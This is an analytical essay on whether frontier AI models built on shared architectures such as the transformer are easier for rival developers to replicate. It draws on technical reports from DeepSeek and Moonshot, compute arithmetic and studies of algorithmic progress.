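# Does a Shared Architecture Make Frontier AI Models Easier to Replicate?

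## What counts as a shared architecture, and what counts as replication?

Most leading artificial intelligence (AI) models are built on a few published designs and training methods. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Image generators mostly use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, and many systems that relate images to text use contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Whether this common base makes it easier for other developers to reproduce what the best models can do matters to two kinds of policy. Policies that limit who can use or download a model achieve little for long if a rival can soon train an equivalent. Policies that aim to slow the spread of capabilities, or to prepare for it, depend on a guess about what holds other developers back.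 Because the designs were published years ago, there is still something to control only if the hard part is chips, data or practical experience.

### The parts of a model

An architecture is the layout of a neural network's computations. People often use the word loosely for whatever makes a model good, but the architecture is one ingredient among several. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes a machine translation system small enough to illustrate each ingredient. Its architecture had two stacks of six layers, which passed along vectors of 512 numbers. Its training objective, the score that training tries to improve, measured how well the network predicted the next word of the translation. The data were about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. The training procedure included details such as a learning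 rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) that rose for 4,000 steps and then fell. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, was about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for the smaller version, or 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics chips.

A training run produces the model's weights, the numbers the network has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. If anyone can download them, the model is open-weight.

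A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given date, has all these parts on a far larger scale, and usually two more. The first is post-training, in which developers train the model further after its initial pass over a large body of data, by fine-tuning it on smaller, chosen datasets or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of large language models (LLMs) by the machine learning writer Raschka, describes two models that share an architecture but differ in post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced V3 in December 2024 and a month later released R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning. The second is the software around the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) lists things a deployed system may need, such as extra modules, rules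 on permitted outputs, filters for toxic text and checks of answers against documents.

### The transformer, the diffusion model and contrastive learning

Text enters a transformer as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), each in the form of a vector. In every layer an operation named attention mixes information between positions. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

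$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key vector, and softmax is the function that turns scores into positive weights with a sum of one. Take the sentence "the dog that chased the cats was tired". Suppose that the query of "was" scores 2 against the key of "dog" and 0 against that of "cats". Leaving the other words aside, softmax gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the new vector for "was" draws mostly on "dog". A small ordinary network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the whole thing.

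The design had an important practical advantage over recurrent networks, the earlier standard for text, because an attention layer processes all positions together, which suits graphics chips. A recurrent network processes one position after another, so a sentence of n words takes on the order of n sequential steps. The attention formula also isn't specific to language, so it works on anything that a developer can cut into tokens.

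Diffusion models start from a different idea, which goes back to *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). One of the demonstrations there filled in a missing square in a photograph of tree bark. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, then showed that the method could produce high-quality images. To train such a model, take a photograph of a dog, x₀, and mix it with random noise, ε:

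$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step t goes from 1 to 1,000. When it equals 0.25, the mixture contains the dog picture at half strength and the noise at about 0.87. The network takes the mixture and the step number and estimates the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. Because the developer added the noise, the right answer is already known and nobody has to label the pictures. To generate a new image, the developer starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, uses the same procedure to place atoms.

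Contrastive learning yields vectors that summarize an input, and these are useful for search, classification and as parts of other models. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, learns from images and their captions. The usual loss comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who named it InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{f(x^{+},c)}{\sum_j f(x_j,c)}\right]$$

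In the caption example, c is an image, x⁺ is its true caption, and f is a positive score for how well a caption fits the image. The sum runs over the true caption and a set of wrong ones, and 𝔼 is the average over training examples. If the true caption scores 8 and two wrong ones score 1 each, the fraction is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.22. A network that could not distinguish the captions would score all three equally, making the fraction one third and the loss about 1.10. Eight years later, *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes InfoNCE as the standard contrastive objective.

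### Only one of them is an architecture

The transformer is an architecture, contrastive learning is an objective, and diffusion is a procedure for generating data that brings its own objective. The three are often listed side by side, but contrastive learning and diffusion usually run on either transformers or convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters over an image or a sound.

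Van den Oord and colleagues wrote that their framework could use any type of encoder, and they used convolutional encoders for speech and images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained eight versions of CLIP with the same loss. Five used a convolutional network to process images, and three used a transformer. Ho and colleagues built their diffusion model with a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks an image and then expands it.

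In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net in a diffusion model with a transformer. An existing convolutional network first compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image to a 32-by-32 grid. In their best model, they cut that grid into 256 two-by-two patches and fed these to the transformer as tokens. They kept nearly all the training settings of an earlier U-Net model. They evaluated the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The largest model reached 2.27 on the ImageNet benchmark, ahead of every earlier diffusion model, and Peebles and Xie concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images were not crucial. They also expected that a common architecture would let diffusion models inherit training recipes from other fields.

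Other developers followed. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that transformers have replaced the U-Net as the backbone of advanced diffusion models. But *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the design as a hybrid, because a convolutional network still compresses the data. Nearly all large image and video generators now work on such compressed data, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

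A team that copies a model's architecture but not its training objective can get much worse results. Ho and colleagues compared training losses with the same network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The loss that follows directly from the theory gave an FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, of 13.51. A simplified version, which drops the weighting of the different noise levels, gave 3.17.

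Whether two models share an architecture also depends on how alike their designs must be to count as shared. Raschka finds GPT-2, from 2019, surprisingly similar in structure to the much later DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4. But developers now encode word order differently and let groups of attention heads share keys and values to save memory. Many also use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, so V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. Raschka writes in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that the basic transformer block "remains recognizable" in Google's Gemma 4, from 2026. The 12-billion-parameter variant of Gemma 4 goes further towards a single design for text, images and sound. It feeds image patches and sound directly into the same transformer that processes text, according to Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*.

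ByteByteGo's newsletter article *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes the convergence more strongly, stating that every major open-weight language model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. That may be true of the very largest models, but Raschka's survey also includes families such as Qwen3, which has several "dense" models that use all their weights for every token.

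Small differences within an architecture family can matter a good deal. A diffusion transformer needs some way to take in the step number and the kind of picture wanted. Peebles and Xie tried adding this information as extra tokens and also tried using it to rescale the signals inside each layer. After 400,000 training steps, their best rescaling variant had little more than half the FID of the extra-token version, though both are diffusion transformers. It is harder to say which details matter for language models because, as Raschka points out, data and training techniques vary widely and developers often document them poorly.

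All this evidence comes from models with public designs. Outsiders know less about the closed ones. *At the base, the architecture wars are over*, from another newsletter, The Integrated Intelligence, reports only a widespread belief that the closed flagships follow the same broad recipe. That is plausible, given how freely researchers and papers have circulated, but it is still an inference.

### Where the idea of homogenization comes from

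Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred people convened at Stanford University, named this convergence "homogenization". They defined it as the consolidation of methods for building machine learning systems across a wide range of applications. They were writing about foundation models, which they defined as models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and they described the recent history of AI as a series of such consolidations. Machine learning let many applications use one general algorithm. Deep learning let them use one network architecture in place of features that experts had built by hand for each task. With foundation models, people shared the model itself.

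That word covers two separate developments. First, researchers in different fields had begun to use the same methods. Bommasani and colleagues list transformer-based work on text, images, speech, tables, protein sequences, organic molecules and reinforcement learning. Second, developers of language software had begun to build on the same few models, so almost every leading system in the field was adapted from BERT (a 2018 Google model) or one of a few others. Only the shared methods bear directly on whether a newcomer can train an equal model, because a developer who adapts BERT is using a leader's model rather than reproducing it.

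Most of the worry at the time was about shared models. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a companion essay from Stanford CRFM, called their reuse a double-edged sword because both improvements and flaws in one model spread to everything built on it. Later papers have extended the term in other ways. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines "outcome homogenization", where the same individuals get bad results from many different systems, and tests whether shared data and shared models make it worse. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) comes closer to the sense needed here. It treats the standard combination of transformers and training by backpropagation (the usual way to compute adjustments to the weights) as a recipe, and objects that the field is oversimplifying that recipe and locking it in.

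Bommasani and colleagues, who named the shared base, expected the best models to become harder to reproduce despite convergence. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a restricted interface and had not released the training data even for GPT-2. The vast majority of researchers could not train such models because of the cost of computation and the difficulty of the engineering. Volunteer efforts existed, but Bommasani and colleagues thought the gap between private and open models would probably stay large or grow, and that the barrier to entry "will continue to rise" until even start-ups found it hard to compete.

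### Four things that people call copying

The leader is the developer that first reaches a capability, a follower is one that reaches it later, and the lag is the time between them. Someone who says a follower has "copied" a leader's model may mean any of four things.

The follower may have obtained the leader's weights by download, purchase or theft. It then has an exact copy of the model, without having to train it or understand how it was made. A familiar architecture helps a little because existing software can run the model, but the copy depends on having the weights. BERT was an early example, since its weights were available to everyone but few researchers could have afforded to train such a model themselves.

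The follower may instead have re-run a published recipe, which takes the architecture, the same or similar data, the training settings and enough compute. Even a faithful re-run gives different weights, because training starts from random numbers, but the model's abilities should be similar. Complete recipes are uncommon. Raschka singles out OLMo, a series from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, for publishing its training data, code and detailed reports, and adds that OLMo models are unlikely to top any leaderboard.

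A follower can also reach the same capability with a different architecture, different data or a different training method. Peebles and Xie, for example, used a transformer to match and then pass the U-Net models. Some approaches still depend on the leader, such as distillation, in which the follower trains on the outputs of the leader's model.

Finally, the follower may have matched only some benchmarks. The diffusion models of Ho and colleagues had better FID scores than most published models, but they were not competitive with other models that report log likelihood, a measure of how much probability a model gives to real images. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was much more robust than conventional image classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. FID scores also depend on which real images are used for comparison. Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 against the training set,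 as was customary, but 5.24 against the test set.

Replication means training a new model that matches an earlier model's capabilities, whether or not by the same recipe. Obtaining the earlier model's weights does not count, and matching it on a few benchmarks is at best partial evidence of replication. The distinction matters for policy because different measures hinder different kinds of copying. A ban on publishing weights stops downloads but does not stop a developer from repeating the recipe. Secrecy about methods makes the recipe harder to repeat, but probably does much less to hinder a capable team that knows the goal is reachable and looks for its own method.

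### A claim that evidence could refute

The claim that a shared architecture makes replication easier is almost a truism in its weak form, since reading about the transformer surely saves a follower some of the effort of inventing it. The version that matters to policy is that, among followers with similar compute, data and staff, those who can use the leader's published architecture and training methods match its capabilities much sooner, or with much less training compute, than those who cannot.

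That could turn out to be false. If several quite different architectures gave about the same results from the same data and compute, knowing which one the leader chose would be worth little. If followers who had the full design still took years to catch up, and the length of the lag depended on their compute or data instead, the shared architecture would be at most a precondition that nearly everyone already meets. The claim would gain support if lags were consistently shorter where leaders had published their designs than where they had kept them secret, or if teams with modest resources regularly caught up once a design came out.

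The claim can be true even if replication gets harder overall, because a public design can remove one obstacle while others grow. This is roughly what Bommasani and colleagues expected. A change in the number of developers who can reach the frontier therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true. The number could fall because other obstacles grew, or rise because chips got cheaper and training methods improved.

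The main difficulty is finding a comparison group. Nearly every serious developer has had access to the transformer since 2017, so there are hardly any followers without it. Swaps like the one by Peebles and Xie, which change the network and leave most other things alone, come closest to a controlled test. They can measure how much an architecture contributes to performance, but the only evidence of how long a follower would have needed to find it alone is historical.

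## How does a common architecture make copying easier?

A common architecture can save a follower work in four ways. The follower doesn't have to search for a design, and it can use software and chips that others have tuned to that design. It can reuse settings and scaling laws (formulas that predict the results of larger training runs from small ones). It can also hire engineers who have built something similar elsewhere. How much searching the follower avoids depends on what a published design contains.

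### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of a large model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 37 billion active weights per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb turns those two numbers into training compute:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of weights that each token uses and D is the number of tokens. Producing a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. For V3 that gives

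$$6 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times (1.48\times10^{13}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is a million times the compute used for the smaller 2017 translation model, although both models are built from transformer blocks. N must count only the active weights, because a mixture-of-experts layer does no arithmetic with the experts it skips. Using all 671 billion weights would overestimate the compute 18-fold. The rule also omits attention's comparisons between tokens, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

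DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours for this stage, which comes to about 340 trillion operations per second from each chip. With 2,048 chips, the run took just under two months. A follower whose software ran half as fast would need 5.3 million chip-hours to train the same model.

DeepSeek put the cost of all stages of training at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. A company that copies a published design can skip some of that work, but DeepSeek did not say how much the work cost.

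| Ingredient | What the report gives a follower | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, 128 attention heads, 256 selectable experts in most layers with 8 active per token | Very little |
| Training settings | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch sizes, spread of the initial random weights | How DeepSeek arrived at most of these values |
| Data | Number of tokens; more mathematics, code and languages than for the previous model | Sources, proportions and filters |
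| Software | How DeepSeek's in-house framework divides the model among chips, and how it uses 8-bit arithmetic | The framework's code |
| Post-training | Size of the fine-tuning set (1.5 million examples), types of reward, reinforcement learning formula | The examples, and the internal R1 model that generated many of them |

A competent team could code an identical network from this description, but it could not assemble the same 14.8 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had similarly published the two main architectural changes in its Kimi K3 model before announcing it in July 2026, but did not disclose the training data and methods at launch, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

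### How Moonshot reused the design

Moonshot had built an earlier model, Kimi K2, on DeepSeek's design and released it in July 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released V3. The announcement page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, describes K2 as a larger version of the company's own Moonlight, which had an architecture similar to V3's. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares the designs of K2 and V3. Both have 61 layers and activate 8 selectable experts and one permanent expert per token. Moonshot raised the number of selectable experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads to 64. The total number of weights rose by 54% to 1.04 trillion, but the number of active weights fell to 32.6 billion.

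Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 8% less than for V3. Borrowing V3's design spared Moonshot much of the work of finding an architecture, but it barely reduced the computation needed for training.

Moonshot also reports that K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while a March 2025 update of V3 scored 38.8%. The two models had similar architectures and compute, so most of that difference probably came from other things. Moonshot had used a different optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights during training), rewritten some of its best training texts so the model could learn more from them, and generated many examples of tool use for post-training.

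### What carries over from small runs

Moonshot used small experiments to decide what to change from V3 when designing K2. In one series, models with a ratio of total to active experts of 48 reached the same loss with 1.69 times less compute than models with a ratio of 8, and 1.15 times less than models with V3's ratio of 32. In another series, doubling the number of attention heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but raised the compute for running the model by 83% at a text length of 128,000 tokens. Each training run in that series used at most 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.03% of the compute for K2's main run.

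DeepSeek likewise tested 8-bit arithmetic on two smaller models, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. A follower who starts from a familiar architecture can read many such results and check a new idea cheaply before risking the full budget on it.

However, results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. DeepSeek tested an extra training objective, in which the model also predicts the token after the next one. In a model with 15.7 billion weights, this raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 50.0 to 53.3. In a model with 228.7 billion weights, the MMLU score fell slightly, from 67.5 to 66.6, although scores on most other tests still improved.

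Moonshot ran into a worse problem when it replaced AdamW, the usual optimizer and the one DeepSeek had used, with Muon, which let a model learn more from each token. In a trial with 53 billion weights, some attention scores soon passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. One standard remedy did not work with the form of attention that Moonshot had taken from DeepSeek, so the company had to invent another, which shrinks the query and key weights whenever a score passes 100. The borrowed architecture had worked with AdamW, but training it with a different optimizer required new research.

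Published scaling laws can also become a poor guide to practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the research group's findings, reports that recent open-weight models train on 20 times more data per weight than the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws suggest. V3 trained on 400 tokens per active weight, against Chinchilla's roughly 20. Developers accept the extra training because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A developer who tried to copy such a model by following the 2022 formula exactly would train a quite different one.

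### Software, chips and skills

Much of the basic software is free to use. PyTorch is a general library for programming neural networks, and Nvidia's Megatron splits the training of large transformers across many chips. FlashAttention computes attention quickly with little memory, and vLLM runs finished models for users. In the essay *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?*, Stanford computer scientist Ré observes that FlashAttention is in all of these models and that "we all use basically the same tools".

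The shared tools help less when a developer departs from the common design or trains at a new scale. DeepSeek wrote its training framework from scratch. Its model's experts were spread across different machines, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's engineers overlapped the two and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's newer form of attention did not fit the usual way of storing earlier text for reuse, so Moonshot wrote new code and contributed it to vLLM. Once such code is public, other developers who adopt the design can use it for free.

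Chips adapt too, though more slowly. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in its 8-bit arithmetic in small groups, so that one extreme value would not reduce the precision of all the others. The H800 had no built-in support for this, so DeepSeek had to program a workaround. By then Nvidia had announced support for a similar format in its next generation of chips, and DeepSeek's report lists further requests to chip makers.

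In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert and Brand say adaptation has become much quicker. A year earlier, developers released their weights and left everyone else to work out how to run them. Now the changes to vLLM are often ready days or weeks before a release. Lambert still thought K3's size might add a month before people could fine-tune it and use it at scale. These delays affect people using a leader's weights, and a follower training its own model has far more to build.

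The evidence on skills is weaker. An engineer who has learned to spread work evenly across the experts in one mixture-of-experts model can presumably do the same in another, and a common design lets firms and fields recruit from the same pool of engineers. But it is hard to separate the effect of these shared skills from a firm's other strengths. Lambert and Brand describe Chinese teams of two or three hundred researchers, mostly in their mid-twenties, who keep up with much richer companies. Few researchers that young can have long experience, which suggests that newcomers can learn the methods fairly quickly. Lambert and Brand also mention cheaper staff and computing, a narrower focus, and the lower cost of catching up compared with pushing the frontier.

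### How the open-weight models differ

Ordinary attention has to keep the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which takes a great deal of memory and computation for long texts. Most of the recent changes in architecture are ways to reduce these demands. A model with *compressed* attention (multi-head latent attention, or MLA) stores a short vector from which it can rebuild the keys and values. With a *sliding window*, a layer looks only at the most recent tokens, perhaps 1,024 of them. In *sparse* attention, a small scoring network first picks out the earlier tokens that seem relevant, often 2,048. *Linear* attention and the related Mamba layers keep a running summary of fixed size.

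Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has fact sheets on these designs. The table combines some of them with details from *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) and the two technical reports.

| Model | Developer, date | Weights: total / active | How tokens exchange information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 671B / 37B | Compressed attention in all layers |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google, 2025 | 27B / all | Five sliding-window layers for each full one |
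| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 1.04T / 32.6B | Compressed attention in all layers |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | 69 linear layers, 24 compressed |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, August 2026 | 320B / 18B | 34 linear layers, 11 compressed and sparse |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, October 2026 | 816B / 42B | 46 sliding-window layers, 16 full |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, October 2026 | 120B / 12B | 40 Mamba layers, 8 full attention |
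| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, October 2026 | 1T / 52B | Compressed and sparse attention in all layers |

All eight models alternate a step that mixes information between tokens with a step that processes each token separately, and in all but Gemma 3 the second step mostly uses experts. The models differ far more in the first step, and these differences greatly affect memory use. By Raschka's estimates, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro stores 350 kibibytes for each token of text. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash adds only about 3 kibibytes per token to the part of its memory that grows with the text. It also has separate stacks of layers for reading and writing, as the 2017 transformer did.

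Developers combine these pieces freely. A recent research model, Datology XL, has the layer structure of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the tokenizer of DeepSeek V4. Z.ai's GLM-5 used DeepSeek's sparse attention by February 2026, according to ByteByteGo's article on open-source models. Z.ai then used Moonshot's linear attention in GLM-5.3-Flash. Moonshot converted the 24 compressed layers of K3 to DeepSeek's sparse attention after the main training, and released the resulting model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by early November 2026. A developer can evidently replace part of an architecture without repeating the whole training run.

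### Shared designs and published designs

A design is shared if many developers use it, and published if outsiders can read how it works. Designs are often both, but they can be only one.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the attention mechanisms in 138 of the gallery's fact sheets. DeepSeek's sparse attention appears in 14 models, 13 of them from other companies. Meituan, Alibaba and StepFun have each described their own sparse attention, and each design appears in only one model. MiniMax's appears in two, both its own. All of these designs are public, but only DeepSeek's has spread widely. The counts are rough because the gallery is a selection and includes several versions of some models. It also includes models such as Fireworks' Ember-1, which inherited its design from the K3 weights Fireworks started with.

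The opposite case, a design that is common but secret, is hard to document. Several closed developers may well have found the same improvement without publishing it, and a follower could then still benefit by hiring someone who had worked with it.

Publishing a design spares followers the search for one that works and often gives them tested settings, while common use brings mature software, suitable chips and experienced staff. A follower who picks a published design that nobody else uses has to do the engineering alone, as Moonshot partly did for its linear attention. A leader who stops publishing therefore takes back only some of the help, because the software and the experienced people remain.

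### Would secrecy or variety slow followers down?

Moonshot's experiments suggest how much a follower would have lost if DeepSeek had kept some details of V3's architecture secret. V3's ratio of experts required 15% more compute than K2's, and even the much lower ratio of 8 required only 69% more. The test runs were small, so a team that knew which settings to vary could have found good values itself. The compute for single runs understates the effort of a search, which also includes staff time and failed ideas. Still, secrecy about such details would probably delay a capable follower by months at most.

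Keeping an architecture secret does less to prevent copying if other architectures also work, and evidence from image recognition suggests that they do. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced a purely convolutional network that competed with the best comparable transformers, at a time when many researchers believed transformers had overtaken convolutional networks for good. It used design choices that researchers had mostly studied separately over the previous decade. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the belief that convolutional networks fall behind on very large datasets. They trained a series of these networks on JFT-4B, a collection of labelled images, with computing budgets from 400 to 110,000 chip-core hours. After fine-tuning, the networks matched the published results of transformers with comparable budgets, and the best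 reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Smith and colleagues did not train the transformers themselves, so differences in training settings could have favoured either side. Image classification is also a narrower task than writing text or code.

For language models, the best evidence comes from hybrids. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-weight model from 2025 with three linear layers for every compressed one, matches the performance of full compressed attention, according to *LLM Architecture Evolution*. K3 has a similar mix at nearly 60 times the size. When Moonshot released K3, it acknowledged that the model trailed the strongest closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap varied a lot by task. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, K3 scored 93.5%, against 92.6% for Fable 5 and 94.1% for Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, it scored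 43.5%, against 53.3% for Fable 5. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the closed models also differ from K3 in data and training, and their designs are secret. But it shows that a model in which three quarters of the layers are linear can come close to the frontier.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) isolates the effect of the architecture much better. It tests three different linear or Mamba-type layers, one at a time, in the same 31.6-billion-weight model, with only a small adjustment elsewhere to keep the number of weights equal. Each version is trained on 300 billion tokens with the same recipe. The layers are therefore interchangeable in practice, whichever one performs best. However, each version takes only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, less than a five-hundredth of V3's training compute.

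All of these hybrids keep some full or compressed attention. Ré argued that even this was unnecessary, because Hyena, a design with no attention, had succeeded on language, and concluded that researchers could have reached similar abilities by many routes. But of the 138 models in Raschka's count, 32 contain linear or Mamba-type layers and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention. Some attention may be necessary for the best results, or attention may have such good software and so many experienced users that few developers want to risk a large run without it. If the second explanation is right, a common architecture helps followers partly because everyone has invested in it, even if another could have worked as well.

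If the leaders used more varied designs, followers would therefore have fewer shared tools. Each follower would have to choose one design and build more of the tools itself, or wait for others to build them. A single company managed this kind of work when it wrote new caching code for K3 and developed a new remedy for Muon's instability. Small teams would struggle more with the variety because they depend more on free software.

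Secrecy could slow followers considerably if a leader found an architecture that was far more efficient than the alternatives and hard to rediscover. The transformer may have been such a design in 2017. The variants that distinguish today's open-weight models don't seem to be, since developers keep exchanging them and get broadly similar results. Ré suggested that AI might be more like gunpowder than like nuclear weapons, which governments can control by restricting a key material such as plutonium. The gunpowder comparison seems fair for the architecture, but a training run like V3's also requires thousands of advanced chips, which governments can restrict.

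## How much of a model's capability comes from its architecture?

Developers can swap many of today's architectures for one another with little loss in performance. But the transformer may have been far better than earlier designs. If so, a follower limited to those designs would need much more compute to match a leader. Some researchers have tried to measure how much more by training old and new designs side by side. Others have compared the compute and test scores of released models to see how much of the difference between the models comes from methods of any kind. Their results seem contradictory at first, largely because they rest on different comparisons.

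### Measuring an improvement in compute

The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new design needs a quarter of the compute, its gain is 4.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) let the compute saving from a new method vary with the size of the training run. They write the saving as a function f(C), defined so that a developer who uses the new method with compute C/f(C) gets the same result as one who uses the old method with compute C. For some improvements f is constant, so small and large runs save the same proportion of compute. For others f grows with C, so a single number for the gain means little without the compute it applies to.

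Most earlier estimates gave a rate per year instead. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of historical models. It estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving it roughly every eight months. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares that estimate with two others, which imply halving times of six and seven and a half months. But a yearly rate doesn't show which inventions produced the gain, or whether a developer with little compute would have benefited.

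### Old and new designs side by side

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. In a small modern transformer, they varied the activation function (a simple nonlinear step inside each layer), the encoding of word order, the normalization that keeps signals in a steady range, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on held-out text. The usual learning-rate schedules barely differed. Activation functions and word-order encodings helped a little, and normalization and the optimizer helped more, though each by less than a factor of 2.

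The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older type of network with the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, the total gain was only a factor of 7.9. They then multiplied this by rough estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The result is about 76, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000, about 290 times as much.

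Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training three families of models at different sizes and comparing how quickly they improved with compute. The first family contained modern transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights. The second, "retro" family reversed four changes developers had made since 2017, in the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. The third contained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer, with up to 20.5 million weights.

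The modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later changes cut the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTMs improved more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text, because language is partly unpredictable. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above that floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

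The growth of the gain follows from the shape of the curves. In each family, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as a power of compute:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}}-1.9=a\,C^{-\alpha},\qquad L_{\text{transformer}}-1.9=b\,C^{-\beta}$$

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the saving in compute gives

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant, which is roughly what happened with the retro transformer. If β is larger than α, the gain grows without limit as compute rises. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer. Going from the looser target to the stricter one takes about 27 times as much compute on that curve, compared with about 100 times as much for the LSTM.

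Extending the curves to the compute of a notable model from 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later changes whose gain does not depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts layers | 2.6× | 12% |
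| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The two changes whose value depends on scale make up 88% of the total, but only the first is a change of architecture, while the second is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Scaling laws from 2020 implied that most of any extra compute should go into larger models, and the "Chinchilla" laws of 2022 implied that model size and data should increase equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction by assuming that developers had followed each rule while it was current, though they acknowledge that nobody knows what many developers actually did.

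### More compute, more benefit

Judging by the two loss targets, the gain from the transformer roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A published architecture therefore helps a developer with a large budget more than one with a small budget. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute. The fitted curves put the leader's loss, measured from the floor, about 14% below the follower's if both train LSTMs and about 19% below if both train transformers.

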